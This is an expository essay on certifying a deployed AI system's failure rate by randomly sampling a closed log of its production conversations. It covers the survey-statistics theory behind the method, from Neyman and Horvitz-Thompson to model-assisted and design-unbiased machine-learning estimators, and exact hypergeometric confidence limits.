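# Auditing AI Systems by Random Sampling of Their Production Traffic

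## The assumption behind a statistical guarantee, and the proposal to replace it with a random draw

Auditing by random sampling estimates how often a deployed AI system fails. The auditor starts with a stored record of the system's production traffic, which consists of the inputs that real users or programs send to it and its responses. A random number generator picks a few thousand entries from the record, and people read them and judge which are failures. The share of failures in this sample gives an estimate for the whole record, with a known margin of error. Survey statisticians have studied households and harvests this way for most of a century.

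AI developers usually test differently. They assemble a set of test cases, run the system on it and count the failures. Either method can lead to the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below some limit. The auditor's random draw supports that claim, whereas developers who assemble a test set have to rely on an assumption about where the cases came from.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

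A typical claim runs as follows. A developer tries a chatbot on 3,000 test cases, finds no failures, and reports with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The reasoning starts by supposing the opposite. If the chatbot failed in one case out of every thousand, it would pass any single case with probability 0.999, and it would pass all 3,000 with probability

0.999 × 0.999 × … × 0.999 = 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.0497.

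A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.1% would therefore get through the test with no failures slightly less than 5% of the time, and a worse one would do so less often. The developer then rules out every failure rate of 0.1% or more, accepting a 5% risk of error. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the number of failure-free cases needed for this limit at about 2,995.

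LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) make such a claim in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*. Their system translates plain descriptions of machines into a formal engineering language and repairs its output until a checking program accepts it. The program eventually accepted the output in all 604 test cases, and they used the same formula to calculate a failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence.

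Multiplying 0.999 by itself 3,000 times is valid only if every test case has the same chance of failing as a case from the traffic the claim is about, and knowing the result of one case doesn't help predict the result of another. Both conditions hold when the cases are drawn independently from that traffic. Otherwise the formula still returns a number, but there is no basis for applying it to the system's users.

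Suppose the developer wrote 30 templates and generated 100 variants of each. If the variants of a template always pass or fail together, the test contains only 30 independent trials, not 3,000. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.1% would then pass every prompt about 97% of the time, and that result would support an upper limit of only 9.5% on its failure rate. Real test sets are rarely as bad as this, but even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the information they provide. Kaur calculates that a set with 25 related prompts per template, and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, provides about as much information as a set of independent prompts 29% of its size.

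Independent test cases can also come from a different distribution than the real traffic. Kaur argues briefly that passing a test on such cases puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, unless someone adds an assumption that links the two distributions. A system might fail on exactly one kind of input, which makes up nearly all of the real traffic and almost none of the test distribution. The test will very probably find no failures, while the deployed system fails nearly every time. Enlarging the test does not help, since the additional cases come from the same distribution.

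### Benchmarks, red-team sets and complaints

The makers of a benchmark, a fixed public set of test items, choose items for their difficulty, variety or convenience. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, reports that 27.0% used convenience sampling, meaning they reused existing material, and only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. It gives the example of mathematics questions taken from an exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Even a random sample from such a pool would represent only the pool, not the questions users send.

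LaVoie and colleagues obtained their 604 cases by running all 151 prompts of a curated benchmark on four language models. Nobody drew the prompts at random, and each one occurs four times. The team is careful to confine its limit to prompts in the style of the benchmark, but this leaves open what the set of all such prompts would be and who sends them.

A red team tries to make a system misbehave. Its members pick inputs they expect to work, and each attempt builds on the last, so Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred such probes as one trial. A clean red-team result would be a cautious guide to ordinary use if every kind of failure that occurs in the traffic occurred at least as often under attack. A developer might assume this because attacks are harder than ordinary use, but a system can refuse every request for a weapon and still give wrong dosages to people who ask politely, and the red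 team may never have asked about dosages.

Kaur measured how much benchmark prompts differ from real queries by comparing two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On a similarity score computed with a neural network, the benchmark prompts scored 0.19 against each other and 0.055 against the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use. The benchmarks may be quite similar to real attack traffic, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such traffic.

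Complaints come from real users, but people report what they notice and dislike. A batch of complaints therefore contains a far higher share of failures than the traffic does, and it leaves out failures that pleased the user, such as confident false advice. Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020), in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, distinguish two ways a sample can come to differ from its population: non-coverage, where the list used to draw the sample omits part of the population, and self-selection, where people decide for themselves whether to take part. Complaints are strongly self-selected, and an auditor cannot work out what the traffic looks like from them without knowing who complains and why.

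### Why a test for independence does not settle the matter

A developer cannot check the independence assumption by running a statistical test on the 3,000 results, because they are all passes and such a test needs results that vary. A very good system would pass 3,000 independent cases, but a mediocre one would also pass all 3,000 if they were variants of one easy question.

Even when results vary, we can't tell from them where the test cases came from. If a random number generator picks 3,000 prompts from a benchmark of 100,000, the picks will pass any sound test for independence, because they are independent, but they will represent the benchmark, not the production traffic. A test for independence only compares the sampled prompts with one another. Whether they resemble the traffic depends on cases that nobody has examined, and if the developer had a proper sample of those, it would no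 longer need the benchmark to support its claim.

Some authors state the assumption openly and try to satisfy it. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) counts whole tasks instead of single prompts, because a new chat session starts without memory of earlier ones. It excludes long-running agents, whose tasks depend on each other through memory and tools. Resetting the session removes one source of dependence between results, but it doesn't change who chose the tasks.

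### Berk and Freedman on convenience samples

The general form of this criticism predates language models. *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (Berk and Freedman, 2001) addressed it to criminologists, who often work with whatever data they can get. In one of its examples, records of police use of force may exist only for encounters in which a suspect needed medical attention. Researchers still compute standard errors and confidence intervals from such data with formulas that assume random sampling. Berk and Freedman argue that using these formulas makes a claim about how the data were produced, and that the claim is usually implausible.

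Berk and Freedman illustrate the options with the example of women living in a shelter for victims of domestic violence. A researcher can treat the current residents as the whole population. Describing them then requires no inference, but the findings don't apply to anyone else. The researcher can instead treat the women as a random sample of a real population, such as the residents of all shelters in the area over the past year. This assumes that admissions were independent of each other, although staff change their policy after bad experiences. As a last resort, the researcher can invent a population of all the residents whom the same social forces might have produced, but Berk and Freedman write that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary."

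*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. The fixed benchmark corresponds to the shelter's current residents. There is no list of the potential items to draw from, and statisticians disagree about whether probabilities may be based on an assumed population like this.

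Berk and Freedman also use a simulation to show how badly undetected dependence between cases can distort the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error). A probation officer decides whether to cite offenders for violations, and the chance of a citation is 50% if the previous person was cited and 10% if not. A researcher who sees 17 citations in 100 cases and applies the usual formula gets a standard error of 0.038, but the true value is 0.058. When the officer instead recalls one of the past four cases at random and is swayed by that one, the true standard error rises to 0.062, but the correlation between neighbouring cases drops to about 0.12, which a researcher with 100 cases would be unlikely to detect. The numbers are invented, so they show only that the problem can be serious. Dependence can easily arise in logged traffic, though, because users copy prompts from each other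 and programs send the same request thousands of times.

Their first recommendation is to use probability sampling whenever possible. In a probability sample, a chance mechanism selects units from a well-defined population, so anyone can compute the probability of drawing any particular set. They admit this is hard work, noting that a strictly random sample of the US population would first require a census costing several billion dollars.

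### The proposal

A chatbot's operator has a log of every conversation, which serves as a complete list to sample from. Users cannot decline to take part, because their conversations are already recorded. It is therefore practical to draw the random sample that the formula assumes. The running example is a log of 10,000,000 conversations from one month, and the procedure has four steps.

When the month ends, the operator closes the log, and nobody can add or change an entry after that. The 10,000,000 conversations in the log are the *population*, the set of cases that the claim is about. The number of them that contain a failure is fixed but unknown.

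Then someone numbers the cases. This requires choosing the *unit*, which is what counts as one case. Here the unit is a conversation. The numbered list is the *frame*, and the sample is drawn from it. The frame should match the population. If the logging software lost 200,000 conversations during an outage, the frame has only 9,800,000 entries and the sample carries no information about the missing ones.

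A random number generator now picks 3,000 different numbers, so that every possible set of 3,000 is equally likely. Statisticians call the result a simple random sample. Each conversation has the same chance of selection, 3 in 10,000, whatever it is about and whoever wrote it.

Finally, reviewers read the 3,000 conversations and give each a *label*, their judgement of whether it is a failure under a definition written beforehand. If they find no failures, the auditor can issue a *certificate* stating, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.1% of the month's conversations (fewer than 10,000) were failures. The *confidence level* describes the procedure, not the particular log. If 10,000 or more of the conversations were failures, at least 95 out of 100 such draws would include one or more of them.

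The limit is still 0.1%, but its justification has changed. Failures in the log may cluster by user, hour or topic, but this does not affect which conversations the random number generator selects. The draw alone justifies the certificate, because the proof only counts the possible samples and assumes nothing about how the conversations arose. Without the draw, 3,000 clean labels would show only that those 3,000 conversations were fine, and the failure rate in the log could be anywhere from zero to 99.97%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same distinction for a fixed set of model outputs, where the labels by themselves give bounds on what is possible and random sampling gives the probabilities. In *Randomization does not imply unconfoundedness*, Sävje (2021) similarly argues that experimenters should be able to name the device that produced their randomness,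 and writes that "an abstract stream of observations from an unknown source will not cut it."

The chances of selection need not be equal, as long as the auditor knows them. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) describes a small case in which a language model had removed names, racial descriptions and similar details from documents for a project on race-blind charging decisions. The researchers randomly drew 103 of the 4,879 documents for a human reviewer, giving each short document a 3.84% chance of selection and each long one a 0.715% chance. Because they had set these chances, they could later correct for the oversampling of short documents.

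Several difficulties remain even when the draw is perfect. A failure rate per conversation differs from a rate per message or per user, and sampled messages from the same conversation resemble each other. Auditors will want to examine more of the conversations that a filter has flagged, which distorts the estimate unless they weight the results. A failure that occurs in one conversation in a million appears about ten times in the log, and a sample of 3,000 has roughly a 0.3% chance of containing any of them. Reading conversations costs money, and human reviewers and automatic graders both mislabel some. Privacy rules may prevent the auditor from seeing part of the traffic. An operator who draws the sample in private can redraw it until it contains no failures. The certificate covers a past month, and the next month will bring other users and perhaps another model, so evidence from later traffic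 is needed to determine how well one month's failure rate predicts the next.

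## Two sources of probability: the sampling design and the assumed model

Suppose the reviewers find 30 failures among the 3,000 sampled conversations. The auditor estimates that 1% of the log's conversations are failures, with a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 0.64% to 1.36%. A statistician who knew nothing about how the sample was drawn could reach the same figures by assuming that every conversation fails independently with the same probability. The auditor doesn't need this assumption about the users and the chatbot, because the auditor's probabilities come from the random number generator used to draw the sample. Survey statisticians have argued since the 1930s about which source of probability to use.

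### Fixed labels or random labels

Number the conversations from 1 to N, where N = 10,000,000, and let y_i be 1 if conversation i is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The auditor wants to know the number of failures, Y = y_1 + … + y_N, or the failure rate, Y/N.

In *design-based inference* the labels y_1 to y_N are fixed numbers, most of them unknown, and only the membership of the sample is random. The sampling design gives every possible sample s a probability p(s), and the expected value of an estimate is its average over all possible samples, weighted by p(s). For example, suppose an auditor draws two conversations at random from a log of four, in which only the third is a failure. Three of the six possible samples contain the failure. The auditor doubles the number of failures in the sample because it covers half the log, so these three samples give an estimate of two failures and the others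 give zero. The average over all six is one, which is the true number of failures, and calculating it requires no explanation of why the third conversation failed.

In *model-based inference*, the labels are random and the sample is fixed. The statistician imagines a process, called a superpopulation, that could have produced many different logs, and treats the real log as one outcome of it. Expected values are averages over these possible logs. Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025), in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*, call such sources of randomness "largely allegorical".

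Zhang and Lee (2023), in *Design-based individual prediction*, show how the two approaches can give the same number with different meanings. A researcher uses the mean of n sampled outcomes to predict each of the other N − n, and wants to know the total squared error. If the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution with variance σ², the expected error is (N − n)(1 + 1/n)σ². If the outcomes are fixed and the researcher draws a simple random sample, the expected error is (N − n)(1 + 1/n)S², where S² is the variance of all N outcomes. The sample variance is an unbiased estimate of both σ² and S², so the researcher reports the same figure either way. The model-based interpretation requires the unobserved outcomes to follow the same distribution as the observed ones, while the design-based interpretation requires only that the researcher actually drew a simple random sample.

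Design-based inference relies on an assumption too. The usual theory supposes that the value recorded for a unit doesn't depend on which other units are sampled, or in what order. Aronow and colleagues illustrate this with a survey in which a researcher puts ten historical rebel groups in Colombia in random order and asks the first three about their membership. Each group is assumed to report the same number regardless of which others are asked and when. Selecting a logged conversation doesn't change its text, so a closed log largely satisfies this condition. The label could still change if a reviewer who has just read twenty shocking conversations judges the next one more leniently.

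### Neyman's intervals and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator

*Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice* (Rao, 2011) traces the design-based approach to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. At the time, statisticians used the term "representative method" both for deliberately picking units whose averages matched known population averages and for sampling at random with the same chance for every unit. Neyman showed that deliberately balanced samples can perform badly when the assumptions behind them are wrong. His example was non-random samples from the Italian census that gave poor estimates for many variables (Valliant, 2025).

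Neyman also dropped the requirement that every unit have an equal chance of selection. He called a sampling method representative if, across all the samples the design could produce, its confidence intervals miss the true value no more often than the stated rate, "whatever the unknown properties of the finite population". The certificate for the closed log gives this kind of guarantee.

With unequal chances, a plain sample average goes wrong because the units with high chances turn up too often. Horvitz and Thompson published the general correction in 1952. Let π_i be the inclusion probability of conversation i, which is the total probability of all the samples that contain it. Suppose the auditor fixes a weight w_i for each conversation before the draw, multiplies every sampled label by its weight and adds up the results. Conversation i contributes w_i y_i with probability π_i and nothing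 otherwise, so its average contribution is π_i w_i y_i. If the estimate is to be right on average for every possible set of labels, it has to be right when conversation i is the only failure in the log. This requires π_i w_i = 1, so the weight must be 1/π_i. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is therefore

Ŷ = Σ y_i / π_i, summed over the sampled conversations.

To prove that it is unbiased, let δ_i be 1 if conversation i enters the sample and 0 if it doesn't, so that the expected value of δ_i is π_i. With sums over the whole log,

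E(Ŷ) = E(Σ δ_i y_i / π_i)

= Σ E(δ_i) y_i / π_i

= Σ π_i y_i / π_i = Σ y_i = Y.

The second line follows because y_i and π_i are constants, whatever their values. The δ_i don't need to be independent, but every π_i must be above zero, since otherwise some conversations could never contribute to the estimate. In a simple random sample of 3,000, every π_i is 0.0003, so each failure in the sample counts for about 3,333 conversations, and 30 failures give an estimate of 100,000 failures in total.

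An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any particular sample, so the auditor needs to estimate its variance. To do that without bias, every pair of conversations must also have some chance of being sampled together. Valliant (2022), in *The Evolution of the Use of Models in Survey Sampling*, notes that survey practice often breaks this rule. An auditor who sorts the log and takes every 3,333rd entry from a random start can never draw two neighbouring entries, so no unbiased estimate of the variance exists. Statisticians usually analyse such a sample as though the list had been in random order, which Valliant labels "pretend it's something else". Drawing each conversation with a random number generator avoids the problem.

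### Royall's case for ignoring the draw

In 1970 the statistician Richard Royall set out an alternative in which the calculation does not depend on the random draw. After the review, the auditor knows the labels of the 3,000 sampled conversations. The total Y is the sum of these labels and the unknown labels of the other 9,997,000, so estimating Y means predicting the unknown part. This requires a model that relates the unread conversations to the ones reviewers have read.

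Suppose y_i now stands for the number of false statements in conversation i, and the operator knows the number of messages, x_i, in every conversation. The conversations in the log average 10 messages, but those in the sample average 10.3. If the expected number of false statements is proportional to length, so that E(y_i) = βx_i, the sample mean will tend to be 3% too high. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is still unbiased, because the conversations in other possible samples would have been too short on average, but the auditor can see that those in this sample are too long. Royall's method corrects for the excess by multiplying the number of false statements per message in the sample by the number of messages in the log.

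Royall's model-based estimate can also be much more precise than the plain estimate, because its error depends on how far y_i departs from βx_i rather than on how much y_i varies between conversations. If y_i were exactly proportional to x_i, a single conversation would be enough to calculate the total. Valliant adds that the bias from an off-balance sample shrinks at the same rate as the standard error, so confidence intervals from such samples remain unreliable even when the samples are large.

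Valliant also sets out an argument from principle. Many statisticians accept that an inference should treat as fixed any observed quantity whose probability distribution is completely known and doesn't depend on anything they are trying to estimate. The list of sampled conversations is such a quantity, because the auditor chose its distribution. Once the list is treated as fixed, the draw leaves no randomness to use in the inference. Suppose two logs agree on the 3,000 sampled conversations, but all the unseen conversations are fine in one log and failures in the other. Both logs would have produced this sample, with these labels, with the same probability, so the sample alone gives no reason to prefer one log to the other. According to Valliant's 2025 lecture, R. A. Fisher argued in the discussion of Neyman's paper that randomisation was good for designing a study but not for analysing it.

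Simulations support part of the model-based case. *Conditional Coverage Properties of Finite Population Confidence Intervals* reports 95% intervals computed from 10,000 simple random samples of 32 units from each of six populations. The share of intervals that missed the true total changed with the sample average of the auxiliary variable (the counterpart of conversation length). An auditor can therefore use that average to learn more about an interval's reliability than the overall 95% figure shows. But in the same experiment, intervals with variance estimates from standard regression theory, a model-based method, were "hopelessly unreliable".

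The argument from principle concerns what to believe about the unseen conversations, given these particular 3,000. Deciding that does require a model or some prior opinion. A regulator may instead want a certification procedure that rarely passes a bad system, and can calculate how often the procedure fails over repeated draws without first agreeing on a model with the operator. Rao cites a similar defence by Smith, who called repeated-sampling inference "procedural inference" and considered it the right approach for surveys in the public domain.

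Random selection also helps an auditor who relies on a model, because it gives good reason to believe that the model holds for both the sampled and the unsampled conversations, as it must. Valliant recalls that Morris Hansen, who led the US Census Bureau's work on survey sampling, feared above all that models would lead people to give up probability sampling.

### Basu's elephant

The best-known attack on the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is Basu's 1971 story, in *An Essay on the Logical Foundations of Survey Sampling, Part One* (reprinted 2011), about a circus owner who wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but can weigh only one. The owner plans to weigh Sambo, an average-sized elephant, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this isn't a random sample, and they agree to select Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 with probability 1/4,900. The draw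 picks Sambo, who weighs y. The statistician says the proper estimate of the total is 100y/99, which is barely more than Sambo's own weight. If the draw had picked Jumbo, the biggest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. *The Circus Example* reprints the ending, in which the statistician loses his job.

The estimator in the story is nevertheless unbiased. Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so the true total is 200 tonnes. The estimate is then 4.04 tonnes with probability 0.99 and 19,600 tonnes with probability 0.01. Both values are far from the true total, but their probability-weighted average is 0.99 × 4.04 + 0.01 × 19,600 = 200 tonnes.

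The story shows that an unbiased estimator can be a bad one, but it doesn't show that design-based reasoning would lead to this plan. Before the draw, the statistician could have calculated that the standard deviation of the estimate was about 1,950 tonnes, nearly ten times the total, and rejected the design. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator works well when the inclusion probabilities are roughly proportional to the values. The elephants had broadly similar weights, but Sambo was 4,851 times as likely to be selected as any other.

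An auditor can make the same mistake by giving a few conversations tiny chances of selection, because one failure among them, if sampled, would dominate the estimate. In a simple random sample all the weights are equal, so this can't happen. Basu's example doesn't affect the 0.1% certificate either, because the certificate doesn't use an estimator.

### What a slightly wrong model did to the intervals

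Hansen, Madow and Tepping answered the model-based school in 1983 with a simulation. They created a population in which each unit has a known size x and an unknown value y. *Generate an HMT population*, by Valliant, Dever and Kreuter, documents software that recreates it. On average y equals α + βx, the variance of y is proportional to x^1.5, and both variables are skewed, as they are among businesses, where a few are very large. The researchers divided the population into strata, or groups sampled separately, with roughly equal totals of x. They sampled a higher proportion of the large units than of the small ones.

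The model-based estimator used a line through the origin, y = βx, but the true line in the software has an intercept of 0.4 and a slope of 0.25. Sizes average 10, so the true mean of y is about 2.9. Suppose the sampled units have an average size of 15 because the design favoured large ones. Their mean y is 4.15, and a line from the origin through that point has a slope of 0.277. At the population's average size of 10, this line gives 2.77, nearly 5% too low. A larger sample drawn in the same way would produce a narrower interval around the same wrong value.

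Rao reports that, in samples of 100, only about 70% of the model-based 95% confidence intervals contained the true mean. Intervals from a model-assisted method, which combines a model with the sampling weights, contained it 94.4% of the time. Rao adds that routine checks may not detect a model error this small.

Roderick Little replied that model-based statisticians should use only models that hold for the sample and whose estimates approach the true value as the sample grows under the design used. In this example, a model with a separate mean for each stratum would have reproduced the ordinary stratified estimate. Rao accepts this for the example but doubts that suitable models exist for every standard design and estimator. The simulation covers one artificial population, and its unequal sampling made the model's error matter more. If the sampled units had averaged 10 in size, the line in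 the illustration would have given the correct mean. The simulation is still strong evidence against trusting a model-based interval just because the model fits the sample well.

### Using a model without having to believe it

Särndal, Swensson and Wretman's textbook *Model Assisted Survey Sampling* (1992) gave the compromise its standard form. The statistician uses a model to predict every unit's value and then uses the random sample to correct the predictions. In the simplest version, the *difference estimator*, the predictions ŷ_i exist before the draw:

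Ŷ = Σ ŷ_i (over the whole log) + Σ (y_i − ŷ_i)/π_i (over the sample).

The second sum is a Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the total prediction error. By the three-line proof, its expected value equals Y minus the sum of the predictions, so the whole expression is unbiased however bad the predictions are.

Suppose a classifier gives every conversation in the log a probability of failure, and these probabilities add up to 140,000. In the sample of 3,000 they add up to 45, but reviewers find only 30 failures. The classifier has overpredicted by 15 in the sample, which scales up to 50,000 in the log, so the corrected estimate is 90,000 failures, compared with the plain estimate of 100,000. The corrected estimate is lower because the sample happened to include slightly too many high-scoring conversations. Its probabilities scale up to 45 × 3,333 = 150,000, while the actual sum for the log is 140,000.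 The gain in precision depends on how closely the predictions match the labels, and poor predictions can make the corrected estimate less precise than the plain one.

Valliant compares the model-based and model-assisted formulas, which differ mainly in how they treat prediction errors. The model-based formula adds the sampled units' errors as they are, which replaces those units' predictions with their true values and leaves the other predictions unchanged. The model-assisted formula first divides each error by π_i, so that it also corrects the predictions for unsampled units. In the 1983 simulation, this kind of correction kept the interval's coverage close to the stated confidence level.

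Statisticians often have no earlier predictions and fit a regression to the sampled data instead. The estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, but it converges on the true total as the sample grows, even if the regression model is wrong, provided the statistician knows the population totals of the predictors. The choice of model can still affect the confidence intervals. Rao describes a case in which they perform poorly even in fairly large samples: the true relation is a curve, the sizes are highly skewed and the statistician adjusts only for a straight line.

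Some Bayesians, who start from the model, have moved towards the same compromise. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* recommends models that include the features of the sampling design and perform well over repeated samples. Everyone needs models for errors that the random draw doesn't control. Rao lists faulty measurements, gaps in coverage and missing answers, which in an audit correspond to wrong labels and lost or hidden conversations.

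### Design-unbiased machine learning

In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) apply the two forms of inference to a common machine-learning problem, estimating an image classifier's accuracy when people can label only a small part of the test set. They use the confidence of the classifier, or of another model, to predict whether each answer is correct, and put the predictions into the difference estimator. For averages, they note, this is the estimator that machine-learning researchers call prediction-powered inference. They also use such predictions to group the images before sampling. The best combinations of these methods needed about a tenth as many labels as a simple random sample on one dataset, but no fewer on another.

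In an audit, the predictions would come from an automatic grader that has scored the whole log. The proof requires the auditor to fix those scores before drawing the sample. If the auditor trains the grader on the 3,000 sampled labels, a flexible model can memorise them. Its errors on those conversations will then be close to zero, and so will the correction, even if it grades the rest of the log poorly.

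Sanguiao Sande and Zhang (2020), in *Design-unbiased statistical learning in survey sampling*, solve this by splitting the sample. Suppose the auditor trains the grader on 2,000 of the sampled conversations, chosen at random, and keeps 1,000 for testing. The estimate is the sum of three parts:

1. the labels of the 2,000 training conversations;
2. the grader's predictions for the other 9,998,000;
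3. 9,998 times the total error (label minus prediction) on the 1,000 test conversations.

Once the training set is fixed, the predictions are constants, and the test set is a random sample of everything outside the training set. The three-line proof therefore applies again, and the estimate is exactly unbiased for any kind of predictor. Using only a third of the labels for the correction wastes information, so Sanguiao Sande and Zhang average the estimate over all possible splits, or over a random selection if there are too many to compute. Averaging reduces the variance and keeps the estimate unbiased.

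The result holds for any design in which every conversation outside the training set has a known, positive chance of entering the test set. With unequal-probability designs, the auditor may know the original inclusion probabilities but not the probabilities conditional on the training set, and then has to approximate them. Sanguiao Sande and Zhang also give conditions under which the estimate converges on the true total as the sample grows, for both simple random sampling and unequal-probability designs. These conditions limit how unstable the learning algorithm may be.

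Zhang and Lee use the same splitting to estimate how wrong the individual predictions are. They prove that an auditor who averages a predictor over the splits can estimate its expected total squared error on the *unsampled* cases without bias. In simulations with 200 artificial populations of 2,000 units and samples of 200, they chose the best of three kinds of predictor. Under simple random sampling, its true mean squared error averaged 8.43 and their estimate averaged 8.40. They also tried Poisson sampling, which selects each unit independently with its own probability, and made that probability depend on the outcome. When the probabilities were mildly unequal, the true error averaged 8.57 and the estimate 8.42. An auditor could use such an estimate to judge how far to trust the grader's scores on conversations that nobody has read, but not to tell how many failures the log contains.

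Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*, ask when a researcher can add the observed values to the predictions for all other units and be right on average. Their central condition, "representative training", is that a unit's expected prediction is the same whether the unit is in the test set or outside the sample. They prove that this holds for every learning algorithm if and only if each unit's chance of entering the test set is the same for every training set that excludes it. Simple random sampling followed by a simple random split satisfies the condition exactly. So does Poisson sampling followed by a split in which each sampled unit enters the training set independently with the same probability. A fixed-size sample with unequal probabilities satisfies it approximately if the sample is a tiny fraction of the population and the split gives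 every sampled unit the same chance of entering the training set. An audit that samples 3,000 of 10,000,000 conversations could easily meet both requirements.

Training a predictor on a representative sample doesn't by itself make its predictions unbiased, as a small example by Zhang and colleagues illustrates. Two units in a population look alike and differ from all the rest, and one of the two is the only failure. A nearest-neighbour predictor gives each unsampled unit the label of the most similar sampled one, so it can predict a failure only when the failing unit is in the sample and its lookalike isn't. With 101 units and a sample of 10, the true failure rate is about 1%, but by their formula the predicted rate for the unsampled units is too low by about 0.9 percentage points on average. An auditor who used these predictions uncorrected would therefore miss about nine-tenths of the failure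 rate. Zhang and colleagues remove the bias exactly by averaging the predictor over the splits of the sample into training and test units and subtracting its average error on the test units, provided that both the sampling and the splitting are simple random.

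## What a random sample of a closed log proves

The certificate for the closed log is the conclusion of an argument with five premises:

1. The log contains every conversation that the claim is about.
2. Every conversation in the log had a known, positive chance of entering the sample.
3. The auditor carried out the draw as specified.
4. Reviewers labelled every conversation in the sample.
5. The labels are correct.

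If all five are true, the auditor can calculate an upper limit on the log's failure rate that will be correct for at least 95% of the possible samples.

The auditor's sampling design sets the chances of selection. Outsiders can verify that the auditor followed the design only if the procedure leaves evidence they can check. Random selection doesn't help establish the other three premises. If 200,000 conversations are missing from the log, they could include twenty times as many failures as the certificate allows, and reviewers who overlook failures may report none in a sample from a log that has many.

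Tests on generated cases have trouble satisfying the first premise. *ASSERT* (2026) describes a pipeline for auditing generative AI with such tests, and it limits its reported rates to the transcripts that its test design produces.

A few unlabelled conversations can greatly raise the upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose reviewers can't open 30 of the 3,000 sampled conversations and find no failures in the rest. Leaving out the 30, or drawing replacements, is safe only if they fail no more often than the others. An auditor who doesn't want to assume this has to count all 30 as failures, which raises the upper limit from 0.1% to about 1.35%.

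The calculation below also requires every set of 3,000 conversations to be equally likely, which is a stronger condition than each conversation having a known chance of selection. Taking every 3,333rd entry from a random start gives each conversation the same chance but makes most sets impossible to draw. If the failures were all the entries at 333 of the 3,333 positions in this cycle, 10% of the log would be failures, but 90% of the possible draws would contain none.

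### The exact limit

Let N be the number of conversations in the log, D the unknown number of failures among them, and n the sample size. Write C(N, n) for the number of ways to choose n things from N. To form a sample with exactly x failures, one chooses x of the D failures and n − x of the N − D other conversations. All samples are equally likely, so the probability of finding x failures is

P_D(X = x) = C(D, x) × C(N − D, n − x) / C(N, n).

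This is the *hypergeometric distribution*. For a log with 10,000 failures, the probability of a clean sample of 3,000 is

(9,990,000 / 10,000,000) × (9,989,999 / 9,999,999) × … × (9,987,001 / 9,997,001) ≈ 0.04969.

Independent draws would give 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.04971, so the simpler formula was nearly right.

To set an upper limit on D, the number of failures in the log, the auditor rules out every value that would produce a sample with x or fewer failures at most 5% of the time. The upper limit is the largest remaining value, which is the largest D for which P_D(X ≤ x) is above 0.05.

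This works because adding failures to a log makes low counts less likely. Scholz (2007) proves this for coloured balls in an urn in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, and the same proof works for conversations. If one good conversation in the log is changed into a failure, every possible sample that contains it has one more failure, and every other sample has the same number. No sample's count goes down, so P_D(X ≤ x) can't go up.

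To prove the 95% guarantee, let D be the true number of failures, and let k be the largest count for which P_D(X ≤ k) is at most 0.05. The auditor rejects the true D only after finding k or fewer failures, which happens in at most 5% of draws by the definition of k. If no such k exists, the auditor never rejects the true D. The only fact about the conversations that the proof uses is how many of them are failures.

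If a random sample of 3,000 contains no failures, the largest number of failures in the log that it doesn't rule out is 9,979, or just under 0.1% of the log. Statisticians use a shortcut for this case called the rule of three, in which zero failures in n trials give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. Quality inspectors use the same reasoning. For a random sample without defects from a finite lot, a standard practice from ASTM, a standards organisation, bases the upper limit on the hypergeometric distribution.

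Suppose the reviewers find 6 failures. The estimated failure rate is then 0.2%, or 20,000 conversations. For a two-sided interval, the auditor allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end and calculates the lower limit in the same way, from the probability of finding 6 or more failures. The interval runs from 0.073% to 0.435%, or about 7,300 to 43,500 conversations, and extends further above the estimate than below it. The usual approximation, 1.96 standard errors on either side, would give 0.04% to 0.36% and so understate how high the failure rate might be. With no failures in the sample, the approximation can't be used because the estimated standard error is zero.

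Exact 95% intervals usually cover the true value slightly more than 95% of the time, because counts are whole numbers and the risk of error can't usually be made exactly 5%. The excess is often tiny. In Scholz's example of a sample of 50 items from a lot of 2,500, the 95% upper limit has a minimum coverage of 95.00011%.

Intervals can be shorter if the risk isn't split equally between the two ends. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021) construct such intervals in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*. For each possible D, they find the shortest range of counts that has at least 95% probability. The interval then consists of every D whose range includes the observed count. They shift some of the ranges so that the interval has no gaps, and prove that their intervals have the smallest possible average size. An auditor may use either method but has to choose before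 seeing the labels, because picking the better-looking interval afterwards would raise the risk of error above 5%.

### When the label is a score

Reviewers may grade each conversation's severity from 0 to 1 instead of giving it a yes-or-no label. The hypergeometric distribution no longer applies, because the log's average severity doesn't determine how often each score occurs. Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 needs only the range of the scores. If they all lie between a and b, and the log's average is μ, then

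P(sample average − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε² / (b − a)²).

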